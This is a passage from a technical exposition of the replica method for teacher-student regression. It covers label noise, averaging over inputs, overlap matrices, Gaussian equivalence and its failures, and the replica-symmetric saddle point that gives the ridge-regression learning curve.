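For two replicas at low temperature and $p=0.1$, the averaged weight is 0.9 when both agree with the clean label, 0.1 when both disagree with it, and practically zero when they disagree with each other, because two students that give different answers cannot both match the same label. If the label were flipped separately for each replica, the three weights would be 0.81, 0.01 and 0.09. The 0.09 is wrong because it would mean that students that contradict each other could both fit the training data without error.

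*Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025) applies the same rule to a network that stores patterns and assigns them to classes. The teacher generates both the inputs and the labels, so its factor is their joint probability. The expression for one example sums over the classes and integrates over the inputs, and is then raised to the power of the number of examples. The student's factor has the same functional form as the teacher's, so the teacher enters the formula as one more replica.

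### Label noise as a frozen force

The contrast between shared and separate noise reappears when one follows the training process itself. A standard model of noisy training is Langevin dynamics, in which the weights move downhill in energy while random kicks disturb them. For the linear student,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac1\lambda X^{\mathsf T}X(w^\ast-w)-w+\frac1\lambda X^{\mathsf T}\varepsilon+\zeta(t).$$

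The thermal noise $\zeta(t)$ is independent at different times, with covariance $\frac2\beta\,\delta(t-t')$ for each weight. After a long time, $w$ follows the Gibbs distribution. The label noise contributes a constant force, $\frac1\lambda X^{\mathsf T}\varepsilon$.

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, average this dynamics over the label noise. In the notation used here, the covariance of the total random force becomes

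$$\frac2\beta\,\delta(t-t')\,I+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda^2}X^{\mathsf T}X .$$

The label-noise term, described as a "frozen noise term coupling both parameters and time points", has no factor $\delta(t-t')$, so it links every moment of training to every other. Different times play the same role here as different replicas in the static calculation. In both cases, thermal noise is drawn afresh for each time or replica and appears only on the diagonal, while label noise is common to all of them and appears in every entry.

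Along an eigenvector of $X^{\mathsf T}X$ with eigenvalue $e$, the kicks make the weight fluctuate at long times with variance $\lambda/\beta(\lambda+e)$. The frozen force displaces it permanently, by an amount whose variance over training sets is $\sigma^2e/(\lambda+e)^2$. For $e=\lambda=1$, these variances are $1/2\beta$ and $\sigma^2/4$. Both cooling and averaging the weights over a long stretch of training remove the fluctuation but not the displacement.

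Kramp and colleagues then average over the inputs, which makes the frozen force independent across directions but leaves it correlated in time. They compare the resulting test error with simulations of 100 weights and 100 examples, averaged over 100,000 training sets, for label-noise variances from 0 to 1.

Their calculation averages a partition function directly, without replicas, which would be a mistake in the static problem. The dynamical partition function is a sum over all possible courses of training, each weighted by its probability, so it equals 1 for every training set. Averaging it therefore cannot favour rare training sets, whereas the annealed average does because it weights each training set by its $Z$. In the limit of long training at zero temperature and without label noise, the dynamical theory reproduces the error formula that Canatar and colleagues obtained with replicas.

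## Averaging over the inputs and introducing overlaps

Suppose for now that the inputs are Gaussian. With the weights held fixed, each clean residual $u_a=(w^\ast-w^a)\cdot x$ is a linear combination of the same $N$ Gaussian numbers, so $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Every component of $x$ has variance $1/N$, which makes their covariance

$$\mathbb E[u_au_b]=\frac1N(w^a-w^\ast)\cdot(w^b-w^\ast)\equiv Q_{ab}.$$

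The diagonal entry $Q_{aa}$ of the overlap matrix $Q$ is the generalisation error of replica $a$, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much two replicas err in the same direction. The residuals $r_a=u_a+\varepsilon$ have covariance matrix $C=Q+\sigma^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}$.

### The determinant for one example

What remains is the average of $e^{-\frac b2\sum_a r_a^2}$ over $n$ correlated Gaussian variables. For a single variable $s$ of variance $c$,

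$$\mathbb E\,e^{-\frac b2s^2}=\int\frac{ds}{\sqrt{2\pi c}}\;e^{-\frac12\left(\frac1c+b\right)s^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+bc}} .$$

For $n$ variables, rotate the vector $r$ onto the eigenvectors of $C$. The rotated components are independent, their variances are the eigenvalues $c_1,\dots,c_n$, and the rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged. The average therefore splits into $n$ one-variable averages:

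$$\mathbb E\,e^{-\frac b2\sum_ar_a^2}=\prod_{k=1}^n\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+bc_k}}=\det\big(I+b(Q+\sigma^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T})\big)^{-1/2}.$$

The proof doesn't invert $C$, so the formula also holds when $C$ is singular, for example when two replicas have the same weights. For $n=1$ the determinant is $1+b(\sigma^2+E_g)$, the factor in the annealed average. If we average over the noise first, the noise integral gives $\det M$ and the input integral gives $\det(I+bQM^{-1})$, and their product is the same determinant.

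All $P$ examples contribute the same factor, and

$$\mathbb E[Z^n]=\int\prod_adw^a\;e^{-\frac\beta2\sum_a|w^a|^2}\;\det\big(I+b(Q+\sigma^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T})\big)^{-P/2}.$$

With 1,000 weights and 5,000 examples, the training set contains five million random input components. Averaging removes them, and the data now influence the integral only through the $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries of $Q$, or three numbers for two replicas.

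Averaging over the inputs makes the replicas interact. Take two replicas with $b=1$, each with generalisation error 1, and let $q$ be the overlap of their errors. Without label noise the determinant is $4-q^2$, so a pair with $q=\tfrac12$ has a slightly larger factor per example than a pair with $q=0$. Over 1,000 examples the ratio between the two pairs' factors grows to about $10^{14}$. With label noise of variance $\sigma^2=1$, the determinant is $9-(1+q)^2$ and the ratio is about $10^{37}$.

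### Conjugate variables

The integral still runs over $nN$ weights, although the data factor depends on them only through $Q$. The next step makes the overlaps integration variables in their own right, by inserting a factor of 1:

$$1=\int\prod_{a\le b}dQ_{ab}\;\delta\Big(Q_{ab}-\tfrac1N(w^a-w^\ast)\cdot(w^b-w^\ast)\Big).$$

Each delta function has a Fourier representation, an integral of an exponential over a variable that runs along the imaginary axis. Call these variables $\hat Q_{ab}$ and arrange them in a symmetric matrix. Up to a constant, the product of delta functions equals

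$$\int\prod_{a\le b}d\hat Q_{ab}\;\exp\Big[\tfrac12\sum_{a,b}\hat Q_{ab}\big(NQ_{ab}-(w^a-w^\ast)\cdot(w^b-w^\ast)\big)\Big].$$

The $\hat Q_{ab}$ are the conjugate variables. They turn a constraint that ties all $N$ coordinates together into a sum over coordinates, so the weight integral splits into $N$ separate integrals over $n$ variables each. For coordinate $i$, write $v_a=w^a_i-w^\ast_i$ and $K=\hat Q+\beta I$. The integral is Gaussian:

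$$\int\prod_adv_a\;e^{-\frac12v^{\mathsf T}Kv-\beta w_i^\ast\sum_av_a-\frac{n\beta}2w_i^{\ast2}}=\frac{(2\pi)^{n/2}}{\sqrt{\det K}}\;\exp\Big[\frac{w_i^{\ast2}}2\big(\beta^2\,\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}\mathbf 1-n\beta\big)\Big].$$

Multiplying over all coordinates brings in the teacher only through $\sum_iw_i^{\ast2}=N$. Two teachers of equal length therefore lead to the same learning curve.

### Two parts of the exponent

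Collecting the factors gives

$$\mathbb E[Z^n]\propto\int dQ\,d\hat Q\;e^{N\left[G_{\rm data}(Q)+G_{\rm weights}(Q,\hat Q)\right]}$$

with

$$G_{\rm data}=-\frac\alpha2\log\det\big(I+b(Q+\sigma^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T})\big),$$

$$G_{\rm weights}=\frac12\operatorname{tr}(Q\hat Q)-\frac12\log\det K+\frac{\beta^2}2\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}\mathbf 1-\frac{n\beta}2+\frac n2\log2\pi .$$

Both parts of the exponent are proportional to $N$, the data part because the $P=\alpha N$ examples contribute equally and the weight part because there are $N$ coordinates. The number of integration variables, $n(n+1)$, stays fixed as $N$ grows, so for large $N$ a stationary point of the exponent determines the integral. The omitted constant grows only as a power of $N$, so its logarithm divided by $N$ vanishes in this limit.

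Without the terms in $\beta$, which come from the penalty $\tfrac12|w|^2$, the weight part is stationary at $\hat Q=Q^{-1}$, where it equals $\tfrac12\log\det Q$ plus a constant. This is the logarithm, per weight, of the volume of all sets of $n$ error vectors with overlap matrix $Q$. For the two replicas above, the volume is proportional to $(1-q^2)^{N/2}$. In 1,000 dimensions, pairs with $q=\tfrac12$ are about $10^{62}$ times rarer than perpendicular pairs, which far outweighs the factor of $10^{14}$ or $10^{37}$ that they gain from 1,000 examples. More data increases this gain without changing how rare the pairs are, since $\alpha$ multiplies only the data part.

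We can also check the signs and factors of two against the earlier case with no data. For $P=0$ and $n=1$, integrating over $Q$ forces $\hat Q=0$, and $G_{\rm weights}$ reduces to the expected $\tfrac12\log(2\pi/\beta)$. The source term from the first section adds $-\beta J\operatorname{tr}Q$ to the bracket, so differentiating with respect to $J$ picks out the diagonal overlaps.

Published versions use different conventions. Canatar and colleagues include the noise in their overlap matrix, sum over each pair of replicas once, and take $P$ as the large parameter. Their conjugate variables equal $-\hat Q_{ab}/\alpha$ off the diagonal and $-\hat Q_{aa}/2\alpha$ on the diagonal. Bartolucci and colleagues sum over all $a$ and $b$ without the factor ½, so their conjugate variables are half as large as those used here. Mixing the two conventions gives wrong diagonal terms.

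The split also shows which part of a calculation must be redone when the model changes. Bartolucci and colleagues allow any penalty that is a sum over single weights, such as the sum of absolute values used in the lasso. The data part keeps its determinant, but the weight part becomes the logarithm of an $n$-variable integral for one coordinate, averaged over the distribution of the teacher's weights. Knowing the teacher's length is no longer enough, because an absolute-value penalty treats a few large weights differently from many small ones.

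### A general loss

Squared error depends only on the difference between teacher and student. With any other loss $\ell$, or with labels such as classes, the teacher's output has to stay in the calculation as a separate variable. Write $h_0=w^\ast\cdot x$ for it and $h_a=w^a\cdot x$ for the output of replica $a$. These $n+1$ numbers are jointly Gaussian for Gaussian inputs, with covariance matrix

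$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}\rho&m^{\mathsf T}\\ m&q\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho=\frac{|w^\ast|^2}N,\quad m_a=\frac{w^\ast\cdot w^a}N,\quad q_{ab}=\frac{w^a\cdot w^b}N .$$

Here $\rho$ is the teacher-teacher overlap, $m_a$ a student-teacher overlap and $q_{ab}$ a student-student overlap. The data part becomes

$$G_{\rm data}=\alpha\log\int dh_0\prod_adh_a\;\mathcal N(h;0,\Sigma)\int dy\,P(y\mid h_0)\prod_ae^{-\beta\ell(y,h_a)},$$

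where $\mathcal N(h;0,\Sigma)$ is the Gaussian density. The weight part gains one conjugate variable for each $m_a$. The overlap $\rho$ needs none, because the teacher's weights are fixed and $\rho=1$. For squared error only $h_0-h_a$ matters, and the overlaps combine into $Q_{ab}=\rho-m_a-m_b+q_{ab}$.

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) uses this description for a teacher and a student that see different features of the same input. The scalar products then include covariance matrices of the features, but there are still three kinds of overlap. The paper derives formulas for the resulting errors with replicas, and also proves them for Gaussian features and a broad class of convex losses.

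Structured inputs can require more overlaps. *On the interplay between data structure and loss function in classification problems* (d'Ascoli, Gabrié and colleagues, 2021) divides the input into blocks of different variance and needs separate overlaps for each block. This works because the number of blocks is fixed. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a student on the teacher's gradient as well as its output. The gradient has as many components as the input, so using all of them would make the number of overlaps grow with the size of the system. The paper therefore projects the gradient onto $k$ random directions, with $k$ fixed. The alignment of these directions with the teacher stays random even in an infinite system, so the paper carries out the replica calculation for a given alignment and obtains a distribution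 of errors instead of a single value.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The running example only assumed independent components of variance $1/N$. If they are not Gaussian, the covariance of the residuals is still $Q_{ab}$, and the central limit theorem makes the residuals approximately Gaussian, provided that no few coordinates dominate the weight errors. Suppose each component is $+1/\sqrt N$ or $-1/\sqrt N$ with equal chance. The excess kurtosis of $u_a$, which is zero for a Gaussian, is

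$$-2\,\frac{\sum_iv_i^4}{\big(\sum_iv_i^2\big)^2},\qquad v_i=w_i^a-w_i^\ast .$$

It equals $-2/N$ when the errors are spread evenly and $-2$ when they are all in one coordinate. A relative error of order $1/N$ in the factor for one example changes $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ only by a constant factor, because the factor appears $\alpha N$ times and $(1+c/N)^{\alpha N}$ tends to $e^{\alpha c}$. This leaves the exponent per weight unchanged.

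The argument covers typical fixed weights, but the integral also includes weights concentrated on a few coordinates, and the teacher itself may be concentrated. If the teacher's whole length lies in one coordinate, its output on these binary inputs is always $\pm1$. For a student with $w=0$ and clean labels, the true factor for one example is then $e^{-b/2}$, while the determinant formula gives $(1+b)^{-1/2}$. At $b=10$ these are 0.007 and 0.30. The Gaussian formula still predicts the correct generalisation error of the trained linear student, because that error depends on the inputs only through the matrix $(X^{\mathsf T}X+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The relevant entries and traces have the same large-$N$ limits for Gaussian and binary components, by a result from random matrix theory.

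In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) separate two properties that this example combines. Performance universality means that Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance give the same error, while score universality means that the trained student's output on a new input is Gaussian. Their experiment uses a noisy linear teacher, independent inputs with a two-peaked distribution, 30 weights and 50 examples. With squared loss, the error predicted by assuming Gaussian inputs is correct, even though the student's output is visibly not Gaussian. When they mix absolute error into the loss, the prediction fails.

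Their explanation is that the student's output is approximately $\mu\cdot x$ plus independent Gaussian noise, where $\mu$ is the average of the trained weights over training sets. The output is therefore Gaussian only if $\mu\cdot x$ is. For the linear student, $\mu$ is a multiple of $w^\ast$, so whether the student's output is Gaussian depends on whether the teacher's is. Their predictions for general losses rely on a comparison principle that they conjecture but do not prove for non-Gaussian inputs.

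Squared loss is no protection if the components of an input depend on each other. Start from Gaussian inputs, set half of them to zero and multiply the other half by $\sqrt2$. The components remain uncorrelated and keep their variance. With 1.5 clean examples per weight and $\lambda\to0$, the Gaussian formula predicts a perfect student. But half the examples are empty, and the remaining 0.75 examples per weight leave a quarter of all directions undetermined, so the true error is 0.25. Yaakoubi and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that smooth functions of an input, including its squared length, fluctuate little. The replica calculation can accommodate them if the average over the scale factor is taken inside the bracket:

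$$\tfrac12\det\big(I+b(2Q+\sigma^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T})\big)^{-1/2}+\tfrac12(1+nb\sigma^2)^{-1/2}.$$

Canatar and colleagues justify treating the residuals in kernel regression as Gaussian by noting that each one is a sum of many uncorrelated terms. The example shows that such a sum need not be Gaussian, and they rightly call the step an approximation and test it by simulation.

### Gaussian equivalence for random features

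Dependent components are unavoidable when the student uses nonlinear features of the input. The standard case is the random feature model, where an input $z$ of $D$ independent standard Gaussian numbers passes through $N$ hidden units with fixed random weight vectors $\theta_j$ of length 1. The student is linear in the $N$ features $a_j=g(\theta_j\cdot z)$, which, given the $\theta_j$, are all functions of the same $D$ numbers.

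The Gaussian equivalence theorem replaces these features by

$$a_j\;\to\;\kappa_0+\kappa_1\,\theta_j\cdot z+\kappa_\ast\eta_j ,$$

with independent standard Gaussian $\eta_j$. For a standard Gaussian $\xi$, the constants are $\kappa_0=\mathbb E\,g(\xi)$, $\kappa_1=\mathbb E\,\xi g(\xi)$ and $\kappa_\ast^2=\mathbb E\,g(\xi)^2-\kappa_0^2-\kappa_1^2$. The linear part of each unit survives and the nonlinear part turns into noise. For the rectified linear unit $g(z)=\max(0,z)$ the constants are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, so noise makes up about 27% of a unit's variance. After this replacement the student's outputs are jointly Gaussian with the output of a linear teacher, and the replica calculation proceeds as before.

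The replacement is plausible because two random vectors in $D$ dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a scalar product of order $1/\sqrt D$. The correlation between the quadratic parts of two units is the square of that product, so it is of order $1/D$. The sum of the squared correlations over $N$ units is about $N/D^2$, which vanishes when $N$ grows in proportion to $D$.

The theorem has a proof in that proportional regime. Fisher and colleagues credit it to Goldt and colleagues, who bound the distance between low-dimensional projections of the true and the Gaussian features, and to Hu and Lu, who follow a path from the true features to Gaussian ones and bound the changes along it. Hu and Lu's result covers both weights fixed in advance and the weights that training produces, which depend on the data. Montanari and Saeed later extended the equivalence to non-convex losses, and other groups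 have proved versions for deep networks.

Many replica papers still rely on results that go somewhat beyond what has been proved. d'Ascoli and colleagues need an extension to inputs with blocks of different variance. They derive it without a full proof, and their predictions agree with simulations at $D=100$. Fisher and colleagues need the student's output, the student's projected gradient and the teacher's output to be jointly Gaussian for a given alignment. The known theorems cover the teacher's output paired with either the student's output or the gradient, but not all three together, because the student's output and gradient depend on the same hidden units. Fisher and colleagues therefore compare the joint distributions numerically on 2,000 new inputs with $D=500$. They find good agreement if the noise replacing the nonlinear part of the gradient is independent of the noise in the student's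 output.

### Where the equivalence fails

With $N$ proportional to $D^2$, the sum $N/D^2$ no longer vanishes, and the student can learn quadratic functions of the input. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) study this regime, with $P$ also proportional to $D^2$, in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*. They find that Gaussian equivalence gives incorrect values for the errors if the teacher depends on only a few directions of the input and the training or test loss is not quadratic.

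Their simplest example is a student that fits all quadratic polynomials of a Gaussian input $z$, which have the form $(z^{\mathsf T}Bz-\operatorname{tr}B)/\sqrt2$ for a symmetric matrix $B$. If the teacher's matrix has many small eigenvalues, its output is a sum of many small independent terms and is close to Gaussian. If $B=\theta\theta^{\mathsf T}$ for a single unit vector $\theta$, the output is $(s^2-1)/\sqrt2$ with $s=\theta\cdot z$, which is far from Gaussian in any dimension. The trained student's output is then also non-Gaussian, because it is a multiple of the teacher's plus a Gaussian remainder. The Gaussian model has the correct means and covariances, so it predicts the squared test error correctly, but it gets the number of misclassified inputs wrong because that depends on the full distribution.

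The remedy is to treat $s$ exactly and replace only the rest of the features with Gaussian variables. Wen and colleagues prove that this conditional Gaussian model gives the correct training and test errors for random features in the quadratic regime, for a large class of teachers and losses. In a replica calculation, this adds one ordinary integral, over $s$, inside the bracket for a single example.

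Replacing clustered inputs with a single Gaussian can fail even for simpler students. Wen and colleagues cite work by Pesce and colleagues showing that, for inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, a single Gaussian with the same covariance gives the wrong error values if the teacher is correlated with the cluster structure or if the clusters have different covariances.

There is no general theorem for real data, but Loureiro and colleagues conjecture that a Gaussian model with matching covariances captures the errors for a wide class of data and feature maps. Their formula, with covariances estimated from the full data set, closely follows the measured learning curves for ridge regression on images of handwritten digits labelled as odd or even. The pixels are not Gaussian, but this is the most favourable case because both the training loss and the test error are quadratic. They also show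 examples in which the measured curves differ from the Gaussian model's predictions.

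## Solving for the overlaps as n goes to zero

After the average over the data, $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ is an integral of $e^{N(G_{\rm data}+G_{\rm weights})}$ over the overlaps $Q_{ab}$ and their conjugate variables $\hat Q_{ab}$. Neither $G_{\rm data}$ nor $G_{\rm weights}$ depends on $N$, so for large $N$ the value of the exponent at one point determines the integral.

### The saddle-point method in one dimension

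Let $f(x)$ be a smooth function with a single maximum at $x_0$. When $N$ is large, $e^{Nf(x)}$ has a sharp peak there. Near the peak $f(x)\approx f(x_0)-\tfrac12|f''(x_0)|(x-x_0)^2$, so the integrand is a Gaussian of width $1/\sqrt{N|f''(x_0)|}$ and

$$\int e^{Nf(x)}dx\approx e^{Nf(x_0)}\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{N|f''(x_0)|}} .$$

The factorial is a standard test of the saddle-point approximation. It has the exact form $N!=N^{N+1}\int_0^\infty e^{N(\log t-t)}dt$, where $\log t-t$ peaks at $t=1$ with second derivative $-1$. The approximation gives $N!\approx\sqrt{2\pi N}\,N^Ne^{-N}$, which is only 0.8% too small at $N=10$. A replica calculation requires less accuracy because it divides the logarithm of the integral by $N$. The square root contributes only a term of order $(\log N)/N$, which vanishes as $N\to\infty$ and leaves $f(x_0)$.

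Conjugate variables complicate the picture because they run along the imaginary axis. Consider the volume of all error vectors $v$ with $|v|^2=NQ$, the case of one replica without data or penalty. Writing the delta function as an integral over $\hat Q$ and integrating over $v$ gives, up to a constant,

$$\int d\hat Q\;\exp N\Big[\tfrac12Q\hat Q-\tfrac12\log\hat Q+\tfrac12\log2\pi\Big],$$

where $\hat Q$ runs along a vertical line in the complex plane, to the right of zero. The derivative of the bracket vanishes at $\hat Q=1/Q$. We can slide the line sideways until it passes through this point, since the integrand has no singularity on the way. On the line $\hat Q=1/Q+iy$ the modulus of the integrand is proportional to $(1+Q^2y^2)^{-N/4}$, which peaks at $y=0$. Along the real axis, however, the bracket has a minimum at the same point. A surface that rises in one direction and falls in the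 other has the shape of a saddle, which gives the method its name. The volume comes out as $(2\pi eQ)^{N/2}$, the correct exponential growth for a sphere in $N$ dimensions.

As in this example, the conjugate variables take real values at the saddle point even though the integral is not over real values. We find the saddle point by setting all first derivatives of the exponent to zero, whether or not the exponent has a maximum there along the real axes.

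### The replica-symmetric form

For a whole number $n$, setting the derivatives with respect to the overlaps to zero gives a matrix equation,

$$\hat Q=\alpha b\,\big[I+b(Q+\sigma^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T})\big]^{-1},\qquad b=\beta/\lambda .$$

This cannot be continued to $n=0$ as it stands, because $n$ is the number of rows. We need a family of matrices whose entries do not refer to $n$. The simplest one has a single value on the diagonal and a single value everywhere else:

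$$Q_{aa}=Q_d,\qquad Q_{ab}=q\ \ (a\neq b),\qquad \hat Q_{aa}=\hat Q_d,\qquad \hat Q_{ab}=\hat q\ \ (a\neq b).$$

This replica-symmetric form is natural because relabelling the replicas leaves the exponent unchanged. That invariance does not prove the form is correct, since a symmetric function can have stationary points that are not symmetric.

For the linear student there is a direct argument. With the training set held fixed, each replica is an independent draw from a Gaussian cloud around the trained student $\hat w$, with covariance $A^{-1}/\beta$. Independent random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so for large $N$

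$$\frac1N(w^a-w^\ast)\cdot(w^b-w^\ast)\approx\frac1N|\hat w-w^\ast|^2+\delta_{ab}\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}A^{-1}}{\beta N},$$

where $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 for $a=b$ and 0 otherwise. All pairs of distinct replicas have the same overlap, up to fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt N$. The off-diagonal value $q$ is the error of the trained student, and $Q_d-q$ is the thermal spread around it. Bordelon and colleagues make the same point with a cloud of vectors around a common centre.

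The term $\tfrac12|w|^2$ makes the linear student's energy strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, even for $\alpha<1$, where many weight vectors fit the labels exactly. The replicas therefore form a single cloud around that minimum. With two distant minima, two replicas could be near the same minimum or different ones, and the overlaps would take two values, which is replica symmetry breaking.

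The argument extends beyond squared loss. A convex energy makes the Gibbs distribution log-concave, and Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz (cited by Bartolucci and colleagues) have proved replica symmetry for a broad class of such distributions. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) also treats the symmetric form as correct for convex problems. According to *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019), the form is always correct, even without convexity, when the student knows the teacher's prior and noise level and samples from the resulting posterior, because the teacher is then statistically equivalent to one more replica.

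### Expanding to first order in n

Every matrix in the exponent now has the form $aI+c\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}$. The vector of ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a+nc$. Any vector whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a$, and there are $n-1$ independent ones. Therefore

$$\log\det(aI+c\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T})=(n-1)\log a+\log(a+nc)=n\Big[\log a+\frac ca\Big]+O(n^2).$$

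The number $n$ has changed from the size of a matrix to an ordinary variable, so we can make it small. Write $\Delta=Q_d-q$ and $\hat\Delta=\hat Q_d-\hat q$. For the data part $a=1+b\Delta$ and $c=b(q+\sigma^2)$, which gives

$$\log\det\big(I+b(Q+\sigma^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T})\big)=n\left[\log(1+b\Delta)+\frac{b(q+\sigma^2)}{1+b\Delta}\right]+O(n^2).$$

In the weight part, $K=\hat Q+\beta I$ has $a=\beta+\hat\Delta$ and $c=\hat q$. The other two terms are

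$$\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}\mathbf 1=\frac{n}{\beta+\hat\Delta+n\hat q}=\frac{n}{\beta+\hat\Delta}+O(n^2),$$

$$\operatorname{tr}(Q\hat Q)=nQ_d\hat Q_d+n(n-1)q\hat q=n\big(Q_d\hat Q_d-q\hat q\big)+O(n^2).$$

The minus sign in the last line comes from $n(n-1)\to-n$. In terms of the differences, $Q_d\hat Q_d-q\hat q=q\hat\Delta+\Delta\hat q+\Delta\hat\Delta$.

The whole exponent is then $Nn\,g$, with

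$$g=-\frac\alpha2\left[\log(1+b\Delta)+\frac{b(q+\sigma^2)}{1+b\Delta}\right]+\frac12\big(q\hat\Delta+\Delta\hat q+\Delta\hat\Delta\big)-\frac12\log(\beta+\hat\Delta)+\frac{\beta^2-\hat q}{2(\beta+\hat\Delta)}-\frac\beta2+\frac12\log2\pi .$$

Dividing $\log\mathbb E[Z^n]$ by $n$ leaves $\mathbb E\log Z=Ng$ at the stationary point, to leading order in $N$.

### The four stationarity conditions

Define $\kappa=\lambda+\beta\Delta=\lambda+\beta(Q_d-q)$. Setting the derivatives of $g$ with respect to $q$, $\hat q$, $\Delta$ and $\hat\Delta$ to zero gives, in that order,

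$$\hat\Delta=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\kappa},\qquad \Delta=\frac{1}{\beta+\hat\Delta},\qquad \hat q=-\frac{\alpha\beta^2(q+\sigma^2)}{\kappa^2},\qquad q=\Delta^2(\beta^2-\hat q).$$

The first two conditions do not contain $q$, $\hat q$ or the noise, so we can solve them on their own. Together they give $\beta\Delta=\kappa/(\kappa+\alpha)$, and hence

$$\kappa=\lambda+\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\alpha}.$$

Substituting the third condition into the fourth gives an equation for $q$,

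$$q=\frac{\kappa^2+\alpha(q+\sigma^2)}{(\kappa+\alpha)^2},$$

which is linear in $q$.

The generalisation error of a student at temperature $1/\beta$ is the diagonal overlap $Q_d=q+\Delta$. The spread $\Delta=\kappa/\beta(\kappa+\alpha)$ shrinks like $1/\beta$, because the energy around its minimum is a bowl of fixed steepness and the thermal cloud in such a bowl has a variance proportional to the temperature. As $\beta\to\infty$ the spread vanishes, the diagonal and off-diagonal overlaps merge, and solving the linear equation gives

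$$\boxed{E_g=\frac{\kappa^2+\sigma^2\alpha}{(\kappa+\alpha)^2-\alpha}}$$

The overlaps $Q_d$ and $q$ become equal as $\beta\to\infty$, but their difference still matters because it enters the equations only through the product $\beta(Q_d-q)$, which stays finite. Setting $Q_d=q$ before taking this limit gives $\kappa=\lambda$ and removes the effect of a finite training set.

Multiplying the equation for $\kappa$ by $\kappa+\alpha$ gives the quadratic $\kappa^2-(1+\lambda-\alpha)\kappa-\lambda\alpha=0$. Its roots have the product $-\lambda\alpha$, so one is positive and one is negative. Since $\Delta$ is a variance, $\kappa$ must exceed $\lambda$, which selects

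$$\kappa=\frac12\left[1+\lambda-\alpha+\sqrt{(1+\lambda-\alpha)^2+4\lambda\alpha}\right].$$

This agrees with the result of Canatar and colleagues for a kernel with equal eigenvalues. The negative root can give an impossible squared error, such as about $-9$ with ten clean examples per weight and $\lambda=1$.

In the linear model $\kappa$ and $q$ do not depend on $\beta$, so the calculation also covers finite temperature. Comparing $\Delta$ with the trace formula for the thermal contribution in the first section shows that $\operatorname{tr}A^{-1}/N$ tends to $\kappa/(\kappa+\alpha)$. Without data, $\alpha=0$ and $\kappa=\lambda+1$, and the total error is $1+1/\beta$, which matches the direct Gaussian integral. The Bayesian case $\beta=1$, $\lambda=\sigma^2$ is a stricter check. There the teacher should behave like another replica, so a student drawn from the posterior should have exactly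 twice the error of the posterior mean. It does, because for $\lambda=\sigma^2$ the expression for $q$ simplifies to $\kappa/(\kappa+\alpha)$, which equals $\Delta$ at $\beta=1$.

For other losses the equations usually simplify only as $\beta\to\infty$. The standard procedure, which Bartolucci and colleagues follow, is to write $\Delta=\delta/\beta$, $\hat\Delta\propto\beta$ and $\hat q\propto\beta^2$, and then take the limit. Bordelon and colleagues use $q$ for the spread both before and after this rescaling. The $q$ in their formula $E_g=q+q_0$ is the spread before rescaling, which vanishes in the limit. Their closed expression for $q$ is the rescaled spread $\kappa-\lambda$, so adding it to $q_0$ would give the wrong error.

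The source term $J|w-w^\ast|^2$ gives the same $Q_d$, because at a stationary point a small change in $J$ affects $g$ only through the explicit term $-\beta JQ_d$. Canatar and colleagues insert the solution into the free energy before differentiating, so they must also differentiate $\kappa$ with respect to $J$. Both methods give the same error. Their printed free energy has $P/2$ in front of a log-determinant where the preceding step implies $\tfrac12$, but that term does not grow with $\beta$ and does not contribute to $E_g$.

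### κ as the effective ridge parameter

If the matrix $X^{\mathsf T}X$ were equal to its average $\alpha I$, ridge regression would shrink the teacher's weights by the factor $\alpha/(\alpha+\lambda)$. On a real training set the matrix fluctuates around its average. Canatar and colleagues find that the student's weights, averaged over training sets, are then

$$\mathbb E\,\hat w=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\kappa}\,w^\ast .$$

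A random training set therefore acts on average like a perfectly even one with the larger ridge parameter $\kappa$.

The excess $\kappa-\lambda=\operatorname{tr}A^{-1}/N$ is the fraction of directions that the penalty controls instead of the data. A direction in which $X^{\mathsf T}X$ has eigenvalue $e$ contributes $\lambda/(\lambda+e)$ to the trace. This contribution is close to 1 if the data hardly constrain the direction and close to 0 if they fix it, so $\kappa$ always lies between $\lambda$ and $\lambda+1$. As $\lambda\to0$ with $\alpha<1$, a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all directions receives no data, so $\kappa\to1-\alpha$ and the student behaves as if it had a ridge penalty even without an explicit one. For $\alpha>1$ and small $\lambda$, $\kappa\approx\lambda\alpha/(\alpha-1)$.

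The error formula has a similar reading. Each coordinate of the trained student is distributed like the solution of a one-variable problem,

$$\hat w_i=\arg\min_w\left[\frac{\alpha}{2\kappa}\Big(w-w_i^\ast-\sqrt{\tfrac{q+\sigma^2}{\alpha}}\;z\Big)^2+\frac12w^2\right],$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. The mean squared error of this solution is $\big(\kappa^2+\alpha(q+\sigma^2)\big)/(\kappa+\alpha)^2$ when averaged over coordinates, which is the equation for $q$. The noise in the one-variable problem has variance $(q+\sigma^2)/\alpha$ and not $\sigma^2/\alpha$, because the student's errors in all other coordinates act on this one like additional label noise.

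The ratio $\lambda/\kappa$ governs the fit to the training set. Take a new example with residual $r$, add it to the training set and retrain. The residual shrinks to $(\lambda/\kappa)\,r$. The mean squared residual on the training labels is therefore

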